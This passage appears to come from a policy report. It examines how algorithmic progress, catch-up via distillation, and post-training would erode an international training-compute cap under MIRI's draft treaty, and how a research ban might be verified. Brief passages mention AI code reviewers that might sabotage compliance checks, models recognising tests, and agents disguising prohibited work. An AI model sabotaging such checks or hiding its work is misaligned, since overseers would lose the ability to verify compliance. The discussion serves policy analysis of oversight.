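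## How fast would better algorithms erode a cap?

Under a FLOP cap, legal models would keep improving as methods and data improved, so even a cap far below the frontier would eventually allow a model as good as today's. How soon depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which recent estimates put at about 1.6x to 60x a year. The estimates differ partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean several different things. Which of these matters depends on where the cap is set.

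### Measuring what a FLOP buys

The usual way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of capability and track how many FLOP developers need to reach it over time. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition by rebuilding 15 open-source models. They found that matching AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, took 44 times less computing by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends on the level chosen. If the level is easy, algorithms seem to matter little, because early models could reach it just by using more computing. If it is hard, algorithms seem to explain almost everything, because early models might have needed an arbitrarily large amount of computing to reach it.

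For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted a formula instead of choosing a level. They gathered more than 200 test results on two old collections of text, for models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a known regularity, that a model's prediction error L shrinks as its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D grow:

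L = A / N^α + B / D^β

Then they let N and D count for more with each later year of publication, at growth rates estimated by the fit. These rates are higher when newer models beat older ones of the same size. A training run uses about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the two rates together give the growth of effective compute. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The data cover only pretraining and stop in 2023, so the threefold figure describes past progress.

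A year later, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured what models can do instead of how well they predict text. No single benchmark spans the whole period, so they put 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, onto one scale. A model's capability C and a benchmark's difficulty together predict the score. They then related capability to training compute F:

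C = k log F + b

k measures how much capability extra computing adds, and b the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the members of a family share a recipe and differ in size. If b rises by Δb in a year, the FLOP needed for a fixed capability fall by a factor of exp(Δb / k). With Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, the factor is about 6.

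The estimate of k comes from only twelve models, and the result depends heavily on which ones are used. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. A low k means that extra computing improves performance only a little, so the formula attributes more of the observed improvement to algorithms.

Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, has since guessed in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that algorithmic progress is about tenfold a year once post-training is counted, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He says this guess could change from day to day. He thinks the evidence is shoddy, but that severalfold progress a year is still likely because the results of quite different methods are all consistent with it.

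### Data, scale and the low estimates

A tenfold yearly improvement is hard to reconcile with the designs of actual models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient. Ho doesn't think their designs differ enough to explain a gain that large.

Better data may supply some of the missing factor. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a representative public training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by 3.7. With both changes measured together, efficiency improved 1.57 times a year. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of MIRI's proposed ceiling.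 They also left out reinforcement learning and synthetic data (text that models write for other models to learn from), so 1.57 is probably low for a frontier company.

Much of the gain from better algorithms may depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 on small models. Even with estimates from other papers added, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain, while the threefold yearly trend implies 22,000-fold. The researchers trace most of the difference to two changes whose benefit grows with run size: the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the transformer that today's language models use, and a 2022 correction to the balance between parameters and data. At a modest level of performance the transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than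 the LSTM, and at a higher level 29 times less. Extrapolated to 2023 run sizes, the advantage is 352-fold.

Some of what looks like steady invention is developers scaling up an idea from 2017. On small models, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total gain of about 76-fold over eleven years, or 1.5 times a year, close to what Patel and Han found by another method. The large-scale part of the argument is weaker because it extrapolates from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude.

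*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical post from February 2026, goes further. It puts improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, at under 10-fold, or about 30% a year, and attributes most of the remaining claims to data, distillation and double counting. Its main check is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a roughly 600-fold drop. The post credits a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of 100 over seven years, or 1.9 times a year. The split is a rough guess by someone who admits having no experience training language models.

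A gain helps a developer under a cap whether it comes from a better algorithm or a cleaner dataset. But if the gain appears only in runs larger than the cap allows, the developer can't get it, and the lower estimates apply.

### Catching up with what already exists

Catching up to a capability that some model already has, with less compute, is faster than reaching one that no model has had. Aaron Scher of MIRI, who also worked on the draft treaty, measured the speed of catching up in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025). He used a series of levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and drew a best-fit line through those models.

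On the median trend line, the training compute needed to reach a given capability level falls 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to the levels Scher trusted most falls nearly 60-fold. The individual lines range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, and the top figure is absurd. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models roughly support this estimate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

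One critic objected that two wasteful early models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. When Scher reran the numbers without them, the weighted average fell to 44, the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. Stronger objections are that newer models fit the popular benchmarks more closely, and that many of them reason at length when they run, which raises their scores without adding to their training FLOP. Even so, Scher and the critic gave similar estimates of how much less compute someone would need to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its September 2025 release. Scher said 20 times less, and the critic said about 13 times less.

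Developers can catch up quickly partly because they can train a small model on the outputs of an earlier, larger one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance for about 3% of the computing. Typical counts of training FLOP include only the smaller model's run. Distillation reduces the computing needed to reproduce existing capabilities but doesn't by itself produce better ones, so progress should slow once followers catch up.

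### A cap at the size of the largest runs

With a cap at the frontier, the rate that matters is the slower one, for new capabilities. Suppose the largest runs had been growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold. Effective compute was then growing 15-fold a year, and a cap that stops only the growth in run size leaves the threefold part. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so the share that survives is

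ln 3 / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 1.10 / 2.71 ≈ 41%.

The fivefold growth in compute is an assumption. Gundlach and colleagues use 4.1-fold for notable models in general, which raises the share of growth that survives a cap to 44%. With fivefold compute growth, the share is 53% if algorithms improve sixfold and 59% if they improve tenfold. The historical share is similar. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that since 2014 better algorithms had multiplied effective compute by about 22,000 and bigger training runs by about a million, so algorithms account for 42% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

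Ho and colleagues estimated this more directly on the benchmark scale and found that frontier capability was rising 0.55 units a year. If training compute stopped growing, capability would still rise about 0.3 units a year, or 54% as fast, though the uncertainty in k allows anything from 20% to 90%. They also converted capability into METR's time horizons, which had been doubling about every four months and would double every seven and a half months without compute growth.

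On these figures, a cap at the frontier roughly halves f, the speed of the frontier. With f halved, the inspectors in the earlier illustration never catch up.

### A cap far below them

Under a low cap, legal runs are at first only catching up. Take 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a 2025 estimate for the largest known run, and MIRI's ceiling of 10^24. The legal run is 500 times smaller. If the FLOP needed for a given capability fall by a factor r each year, legal runs match the large one after

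ln 500 / ln r years.

The table gives the result for several published rates. It repeats the calculation for a cap of 10^25 and for 10^22, the size below which MIRI's draft would leave runs unmonitored.

| Fall in FLOP needed each year | Source | Runs of 10^25 FLOP | Runs of 10^24 FLOP | Runs of 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han | 8.7 years | 13.8 years | 24 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3.6 years | 5.7 years | 9.8 years |
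| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.2 years | 3.5 years | 6.0 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1.7 years | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |
| 16-fold | Scher, median | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 60-fold | Scher, weighted average | 1.0 years | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |

The faster rates are the better guide because developers under a cap would be trying to match models that still exist and could serve as teachers. Under MIRI's ceiling, it is more reasonable to expect them to catch up in two to three years than in nearly six. MIRI's draft could lengthen that period by leaving distillation off its list of approved methods, but inspectors would then have to determine where a developer's training data came from.

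The calculation assumes a steady rate of algorithmic progress, but progress could slow down or speed up. Patel and Han note that most public text collections are selections from the same web archive, and developers can filter a fixed archive only so far. A cap might also slow the search for better algorithms, which would push every date back. AI systems that help with research could instead speed up progress, as METR thinks they already have at Anthropic.

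It also assumes that gains found on large runs carry over to small ones. Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that they had no compelling evidence that modern methods let extremely small models match much larger ones, and they did not observe even a 10,000-fold saving in their data. The assumption is much more plausible for a 500-fold gap, and 10^24 FLOP was itself a large run a few years ago. But the last column of the table relies on a 50,000-fold gap, so its dates could be far too early.

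The estimate for the largest run is also becoming outdated. The previous section's rough calculation for GPT-6 Astra was 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Using that figure adds about ten months to the delay at a threefold rate and three months at a 60-fold rate. However, the delay is counted from when the large model finishes training, and negotiations take time. If a treaty came into force eighteen months after the largest run, the 60-fold rate would leave no delay under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

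Until training runs under the cap can match the best existing models, new models won't exceed the general level of capability that evaluators have already seen, though they might be cheaper or come from a company nobody has inspected before. If the existing models also stopped improving, the inspectors in the earlier illustration would need two years to catch up. At Epoch AI's tenfold rate, a cap of 10^24 would give them 2.7 years and a cap of 10^25 would give them 1.7.

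These dates refer to general capability, and a model can be far better at one skill than at others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that uses images. A developer who devoted a whole legal training run to hacking might surpass the existing models at it well before the date in the table. Inspectors would therefore need a separate estimate for each dangerous skill, and they would have the least time to respond on skills that a small, specialised run can greatly improve.

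### Lowering the cap every year

Governments could try to keep legal runs from catching up by lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), a MIRI study, uses the threefold figure for the yearly fall in the computing a given capability requires. To hold capability fixed, a legal threshold has to fall just as fast. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would drop to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. It would reach 10^22, where monitoring starts, in a little over four years, or in two years at a tenfold rate.

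By then the law would forbid runs that the largest unmonitored clusters can complete in about a week, so the size limit for unmonitored clusters would have to fall along with the threshold. Barnett warns that if dangerous capabilities take less and less computing, countries may be unable to monitor all the computing that could produce them.

Scher and colleagues would let the coalition change its thresholds during negotiations or after the agreement takes effect, so the draft has room for yearly cuts. Choosing the size of those cuts is difficult. If the threshold fell threefold a year while algorithms improved sixfold, the effective compute of the largest legal run would double every year and grow eightfold in three. If the threshold fell faster than algorithms improved, companies could no longer train models as strong as the strongest allowed the year before, and they could fairly complain.

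An inspectorate with the powers MIRI proposes could at least measure the rate better than anyone can now. The published estimates have wide ranges mainly because companies rarely disclose how much computing they used, particularly in post-training. Inspectors would have developers' records of monitored runs and could test the finished models themselves, so they could repeat the Llama exercise each year with dozens of models that share a recipe but differ in size.

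Adjustments to the cap would still need to be slow. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their scale could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of capability gains. It did so within two or three months under moderate noise, but in simulations with no speed-up it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. A yearly revision based on many runs would be easier to defend than a cut after each alarm, but it could leave a real acceleration unanswered for up to a year.

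## Would a cap also slow the search for better algorithms?

The dates in the previous section are based on the assumption that algorithms keep improving at their old pace after a cap takes effect. But researchers need computing to test new methods as well as to train finished models. If a cap took away the computing used for tests, the methods that weaken the cap would arrive later and inspectors would have more time. The amount of extra time would depend on how much computing a discovery takes, and on whether governments limit single training runs or a company's whole stock of chips.

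### What past discoveries cost

Barnett, who also helped write MIRI's draft treaty, used published papers to estimate how much compute algorithmic discoveries took. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. He chose these models because their developers had described the training in detail. For each innovation, he read the original paper, added up the FLOP used to train all the models for it, and noted the speed of the hardware.

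Many of the totals are tiny by today's standards. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 at full speed could run them in about 11 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some of those nine still need many chips at once. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

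Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations could have been developed under a cap on either the FLOP an actor may use in a given period or the chips it may own. A limit of around 10^21 FLOP, the amount used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips probably won't slow it in rival countries either. MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, which is twice the hardware that sufficed for about half of the innovations.

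Developing new algorithms takes more computing each year. Among innovations that needed real training runs, the FLOP used grew 2.5-fold a year and hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold. Computing per dollar improved only 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips don't fully explain the growth. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. The trend may partly reflect researchers using whatever computing they have, in which case the 2028 figures overstate what they would need.

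Barnett left out several things, so his list understates how much a cap would slow the search for better algorithms. He counted only the experiments in the final papers and missed failed ideas and early trials, which could easily have used more computing than the successes. He also left out later work that checked whether a method still helped in larger models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their methods, so the list contains none of their internal discoveries. It also excludes post-training. Barnett suspects that experiments there need less computing, though this could change as companies spend more on reinforcement learning.

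The estimate also has an error in the opposite direction, because it omits how researchers would adapt to a cap. The researchers on his list had plenty of computing and little reason to save it. Under a cap they would run smaller experiments, drop weak ideas sooner and look for methods that need little computing to test. Nobody knows which error is larger, so "about half" is a rough figure that could be too high or too low.

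### Methods that pay off only in large runs

The missing large-scale checks matter because some methods look unimpressive in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better balance between parameters and data. The transformer alone accounts for 72%. It took little compute to find and, at 2017 run sizes, was already ahead of the older LSTM by a factor of about 77. A cap would not have hidden it, though its inventors would have had less idea how large its advantage would become.

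In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published advice on how to divide extra computing between a bigger model and more data. They gave too little to data, partly because their models were small. Within the range they tested, their recipe and the corrected one of 2022 perform about equally well, and they diverge only in larger runs. By 2023 the correction gave a 3.7-fold gain. Researchers confined to small runs could have followed the wrong recipe for years without noticing.

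Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on computing would make improvements harder to discover as well as harder to use. Some algorithms might do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, so a researcher under a cap would discard them. They conclude that regulation, energy shortages or a lack of chips could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

A cap's limit on experiments does less to prevent the cap's erosion than it first appears. Companies might miss methods that help only in larger runs, but they couldn't use those methods while the cap holds. The methods that erode the cap are those that work below it, and companies can test them at full size.

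Scale matters more for a cap at the frontier, because part of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress would stop as soon as runs stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture-of-experts transformer, a variant that uses only part of its network for each piece of text. If developers train the same design with more compute every year, its efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, even though the design hasn't changed. It stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so measured progress against that baseline is zero. If run sizes froze, the 63% yearly gain would disappear too. The threefold yearly gain that many forecasts use might then fall towards the 1.5-fold gain found in small experiments.

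The evidence for this is contested. Ho and colleagues looked for such an effect in 2024 by letting the exponents α and β in their formula improve over time. The estimated change was very small, and a version of the formula in which all progress worked that way predicted results no better than versions with no algorithmic progress at all. But they fitted a curve to scattered published results, while Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled comparisons. The largest model in those comparisons had only 29 million parameters, so any conclusion about frontier models is extrapolation.

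Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper left open the possibility that a cap would also slow algorithmic progress. Their main estimate assumes that new methods raise b in the equation C = k log F + b, where C is capability and F is training compute. Raising b adds the same amount of capability to a run of any size. If new methods raise k instead, larger runs gain more. A low cap would then reduce the value of each new discovery, even if researchers made discoveries at the same rate.

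### Stopping the growth of all computing

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones, and it can estimate how much a freeze on computing growth would slow progress. One milestone is the Automated Coder, which the project defines as an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than do without it. In 2026 one of the model's developers posted a forum comment with two runs in which companies kept their existing chips but their computing for experiments and training stopped growing.

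| When growth stops | Automated Coder arrives | Slowdown in reaching it | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | None | 1.33 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | About 4 times | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | Under 2 times | About 4 years |

The developer reconstructed the fourfold figure by hand. Interviews and surveys of researchers suggest that ten times more computing for experiments yields about 2.5 times more research effort. A hundred times more labour yields perhaps three times more. Experiment computing now grows about threefold a year and the research workforce about twofold, and the developer expects both to slow by 2030, to twofold and 1.5-fold. Over that range, computing raises research effort by 1.3 to 1.55 times a year and labour by 1.1 to 1.2 times. With middle values, the share that comes from computing is

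ln 1.4 / (ln 1.4 + ln 1.15) ≈ 70%.

A freeze therefore leaves about 30% of the growth in research effort. The rate of algorithmic progress doesn't fall to 30% at once, and a simple equation shows why. Let A be the efficiency of algorithms, R the research effort and g the yearly growth of A:

g = c × R / A^β

The constant c only sets the scale, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. R doesn't drop on the day of the freeze, so g doesn't change at first. As A keeps growing, each further gain takes more effort. In the long run g settles at the growth rate of R divided by β, so if R grows at 30% of its old rate, algorithms eventually improve at 30% of theirs. The developer estimates that over the first 12 years algorithms improve at about half their old rate on average. Larger training runs had supplied roughly half of all progress, and they stop growing immediately. Algorithms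 had supplied the other half, so halving their rate leaves total progress at about a quarter of its old rate, which is the fourfold slowdown.

A freeze in 2029 does less because companies would by then own many more chips and be much closer to the milestone. This makes the 2027 result hard to rely on for policy, since 2027 is only weeks away and no government plans a freeze. In the more realistic 2029 run, the frontier still moves at about 55% of its old speed. The inspectors in the earlier illustration would never catch up at that pace, but after a freeze in 2027 they would need 48 months.

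All of this depends on the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Changing one of them, which governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That 21-year range is more than twice the nine-year delay from a freeze in 2027. The figure for experiment computing is also a summary of researchers' opinions, since no company has frozen its computing to measure the effect.

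### One run or all the chips

Barnett's result sounds reassuring for companies under a cap, and the AI Futures result sounds reassuring for inspectors, but the two are compatible. Barnett counted the discoveries that would have remained possible, and his count is weak evidence of how soon they would have come. A laboratory with a tenth of its computing power can still test any idea that fits on its machines, but it tests fewer ideas a year, and most ideas fail. Barnett's figure of one half also counts every innovation equally, though they differ greatly in value. The transformer, the most valuable one, would have been possible under almost any cap.

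The two estimates also concern different limits. The AI Futures runs hold a company's total computing constant. Most treaty proposals cap the FLOP of a single training run, so a company could still do as many smaller runs as its chips allow. By the earlier rough estimate, GPT-6 Astra took 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The same chips could instead do 1,300 runs of 10^24 FLOP, or 130,000 of 10^22.

A cap that limits only run size could therefore speed up the search for algorithms, at least at first. Suppose a company uses half its research computing for frontier runs and half for experiments. If a cap forbids the frontier runs, the company can move those chips to experiments and double the computing it uses for them. On the AI Futures figures, that raises research effort by about a third. MIRI's list of approved methods would guard against this.

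Designs that reduce total computing are more likely to slow the search for better algorithms. In the earlier example of the AI Futures Project's floors, a company's research computing fell to a tenth of its former level. The same figures imply that algorithmic progress would immediately become 2.5 times slower, before the allowance grew back. The hardwired pause would have a similar effect for longer, as the stock of chips suited to training experiments shrank.

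### AI agents as researchers

A company that can't get more chips for experiments might make up for it with more researchers, and AI agents could supply them in large numbers. Whether this works depends on how well labour can replace computing. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, σ. If K is the computing for experiments and L is research labour, human or artificial, research output is

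R = (a K^ρ + (1 − a) L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

and a is a weight between 0 and 1. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can replace any amount of missing computing. If σ is below 1, extra labour helps up to a ceiling that K sets. If σ is close to 0, the scarcer input determines output, and a thousand additional researchers with no additional chips achieve nothing.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ from data on AI companies using two models. In the baseline model, labour and computing are strong substitutes. In the second, which allows for the growing cost of experiments at frontier scale, they barely substitute for each other (σ is about 0). Neither estimate is firm, because the data on research computing and wages are thin. The difference is still informative because it depends on whether researchers must test ideas at full frontier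 scale.

If a cap bars training runs above 10^24 FLOP, no full-size test needs more than that, and a company can run more such tests as its hardware grows. The second model's bottleneck should then ease. If governments instead freeze the number of chips and don't limit run size, full-size tests still need a lot of compute and the bottleneck gets worse. Caps on run size and limits on chips can therefore have opposite effects on the pace of research.

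For small changes, the AI Futures figures amount to a σ of 1, with research effort R proportional to K^0.40 × L^0.24, where K is computing and L is research labour. To make up for losing threefold yearly growth in computing, a company would have to expand its research labour about sixfold a year on top of the usual growth. That would be impossible with people, but conceivable for a few years with AI agents. In the full model, however, growth in coding labour alone can raise research effort at most 15-fold.

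Agents also need chips, and each chip that runs an agent is unavailable for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) treats better technology as both increasing the research work a given amount of computing can do and shrinking the share of research tasks that only people can do. A fixed stock of chips could therefore support a growing artificial workforce. However, the model leaves computing for experiments to future research, so it can't show whether those agents would have chips for their experiments.

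Automated research would also be less useful if its discoveries only helped in large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme case, in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. Even a sudden leap in algorithms then brings no further gains until companies acquire more compute, so a cap on run size would hold however many research agents were at work. The usual assumption is the opposite extreme, that efficiency multiplies training compute at every scale. Under that assumption, research agents would erode a cap faster than anything in the previous section's table.

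The most direct evidence is METR's finding that AI use inside Anthropic probably explains most of the recent speed-up there. This suggests that AI already adds a good deal to research output. But Anthropic's computing power was growing the whole time, so the finding doesn't show how much AI agents would have added with a fixed number of chips.

### Banning the research itself

A cap on computing might not slow algorithmic progress enough, so Scher and colleagues also propose banning some research. Article VIII of their draft covers better and more distributed training methods, the design of more efficient AI chips, and improvements in making those chips. Their commentary also includes better algorithms for post-training and inference. They expect that much better algorithms are possible, because people learn from far less data than current models do.

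An office within the coalition's technical body would sort this research into two classes, with monitoring for "controlled" work and a ban on "prohibited" work. States could not fund, teach, publish or supply chips for prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. But a technique developed for one application often helps elsewhere, and the office would have to predict when that would happen.

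Article IX would enforce the restrictions by having each state appoint an agency to keep in touch with researchers working close to restricted topics, punish violations and store accidental discoveries securely. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track where they were employed, and place auditors in organisations that could easily return to such work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, as a precedent for offering incentives as well as threats.

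The number of people to watch might be manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to building frontier models. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. A small group with a new approach and ordinary hardware could escape notice.

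*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, from polygraphs and sting operations to software that reads a company's code. For secret projects, Scher relies most on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. He suggests paying informants, as the American securities regulator does. It gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. For known companies, he prefers automated tools, including AI systems that review all research code and report only possible violations. Inspectors would have to ensure that nobody could trick the reviewing system and that the system did not sabotage the check.

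Hidden clusters are the weak point. Scher knows of no method for reliably finding every group of eight H100s in the world, and Barnett's count suggests that eight are enough for about half of past innovations. A secret project could make discoveries on a cluster that small, but it would need far more chips to use them in a large model. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors check the code of training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. That would make a secret discovery hard to use on those clusters, where it would matter most, though its owners could still apply it in small runs of their own.

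Even an imperfect ban on frontier research could give more time than a cap alone. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut the effort going into this research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the guess speculative. By the AI Futures figures, algorithmic progress would run at about 23% of its old speed if labour and experiment computing both fell to 10%, and at about 5% if both fell to 1%. Those figures describe small changes, so using them for such large ones is risky. At 23% of the old speed, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would take 6.6 years instead of 1.5 to match the large 2025 run at Scher's 60-fold rate, and nearly 12 years instead of 2.7 at Epoch AI's tenfold rate.

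A research ban would have serious drawbacks. Governments would read researchers' messages and code, review papers before publication, and imprison people for work that is now ordinary computer science. Scher warns that officials could use the same powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Even well-meaning officials could do damage by drawing the line between permitted and banned research badly. The ban would also stop improvements that make existing AI cheaper and more useful, and it would have to last as long as the cap did.

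AI agents make it easier to hide a project that breaks the cap. A secret project today needs rare experts as well as chips, and experts can expose it when they talk, resign or go to conferences. Once models can do the research, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Agents also make enforcement easier in one way, because monitoring their work raises fewer objections than monitoring people. But inspectors could only monitor agents on chips they know about, and agents or their users might disguise the work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest building models that refuse to help break an agreement. They think this is probably feasible for the models of 2024 after a few years of work, and perhaps extremely difficult for later ones. Most of the methods they survey also need years of development before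 anyone could use them.

An inspectorate's ordinary tests could help too. If training compute is capped and research is restricted, models should stop improving, so an unexplained jump in test scores would suggest that someone is breaking the rules. Scher treats such a jump only as grounds for an investigation, because nobody can accurately predict how capable a model should be, and models increasingly recognise tests. The method also requires access to the model, which a secret project would never give. Inspectors can't detect a jump until they can measure the new capability, so if their tests for a skill are nine months behind, the warning could come nine months late.

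## How much could models that already exist be improved?

Even if a cap on new training runs were combined with a ban on research into new methods, companies would still have every model they had already trained and well-known ways of training those models further. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have openly released weights, so anyone with enough chips can modify them. Inspectors would need to know how much better these models could get, because their tests would have to keep up with them too.

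### How a finished model gains ability

A base model continues whatever text it receives. Given an exam question, it may write an answer or another question, because both are common in its training text. Post-training makes a model use what it knows more reliably and can teach it new skills.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect examples of requests with good responses and adjust the weights so that the model is more likely to produce those responses. They can also first continue pretraining on specialised text, such as code.

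Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score them, but no model answers. A developer gives the model a programming problem, for example, and has it make many attempts, which software then tests. If r is the score of one attempt and r̄ the average score, the basic rule changes the weights w by

Δw ∝ (r − r̄) × ∇ log p(attempt)

where p(attempt) is the probability that the model would produce that attempt, and ∇ log p is the direction in which changing the weights raises that probability fastest. Attempts that score above average become more likely and those below average become less likely. Developers repeat this over a huge number of tasks. It is how they produce reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

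Distillation can also improve a finished model by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's step-by-step solutions to problems. The strongest model has no stronger one to learn from, but a model can sometimes generate its own training data. In one experiment, models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a program checked the solutions, and the models trained on the correct ones.

### Compute-equivalent gain

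*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares such methods by converting their benefits into pretraining compute. If a model trained with C FLOP is fine-tuned and then tested, the paper estimates the compute C′ that an ordinary model would have needed to get the same score without the fine-tuning. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, so a gain of 5 means that the method helped as much as using five times the pretraining compute.

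Most of the methods they surveyed had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training compute and sometimes less than 0.01%. The survey also includes prompting and other methods that leave the weights alone. These are some of the methods that change them:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost, as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | About 0.1% |
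| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Over 67 on hard maths, about 5 on easier science tests | About 10% |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% |
| Training on the model's own checked puzzles | Over 22 on coding | About 0.04% |
| Training on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.3% |

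Davidson and colleagues worked from published results, which often gave only a lower bound, and ran no experiments. They don't put much confidence in any single figure. The gains also differ greatly between tasks. A gain of 67 on maths doesn't make a model as good overall as one with 67 times the pretraining. But someone who wants a model for one dangerous task only needs it to improve at that task.

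Reasoning models appeared the following year, and Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure to them. It fits a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores within one family of models, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match the reasoning version. On a set of very hard science questions, matching OpenAI's o1 would have taken about 9 times the pretraining compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. Across several pairs of models, this multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10, while the reasoning versions probably needed less than 20% more training compute.

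Some of that gain comes from longer reasoning when the model runs. Using Anthropic's Claude models, Epoch AI attributes about half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the extra training, which makes the training alone worth about a threefold increase in pretraining. This estimate rests on very few models and on a guess about which ones share a base model. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks showed no improvement, and the largest improvements were in subjects such as maths, where software can check an answer. Hacking results can also be checked, so hacking may be one of the skills that further training improves most.

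### GPT-5 and the growth of reinforcement learning

OpenAI used to train each new generation of GPT with about 100 times more compute than the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year. It still did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

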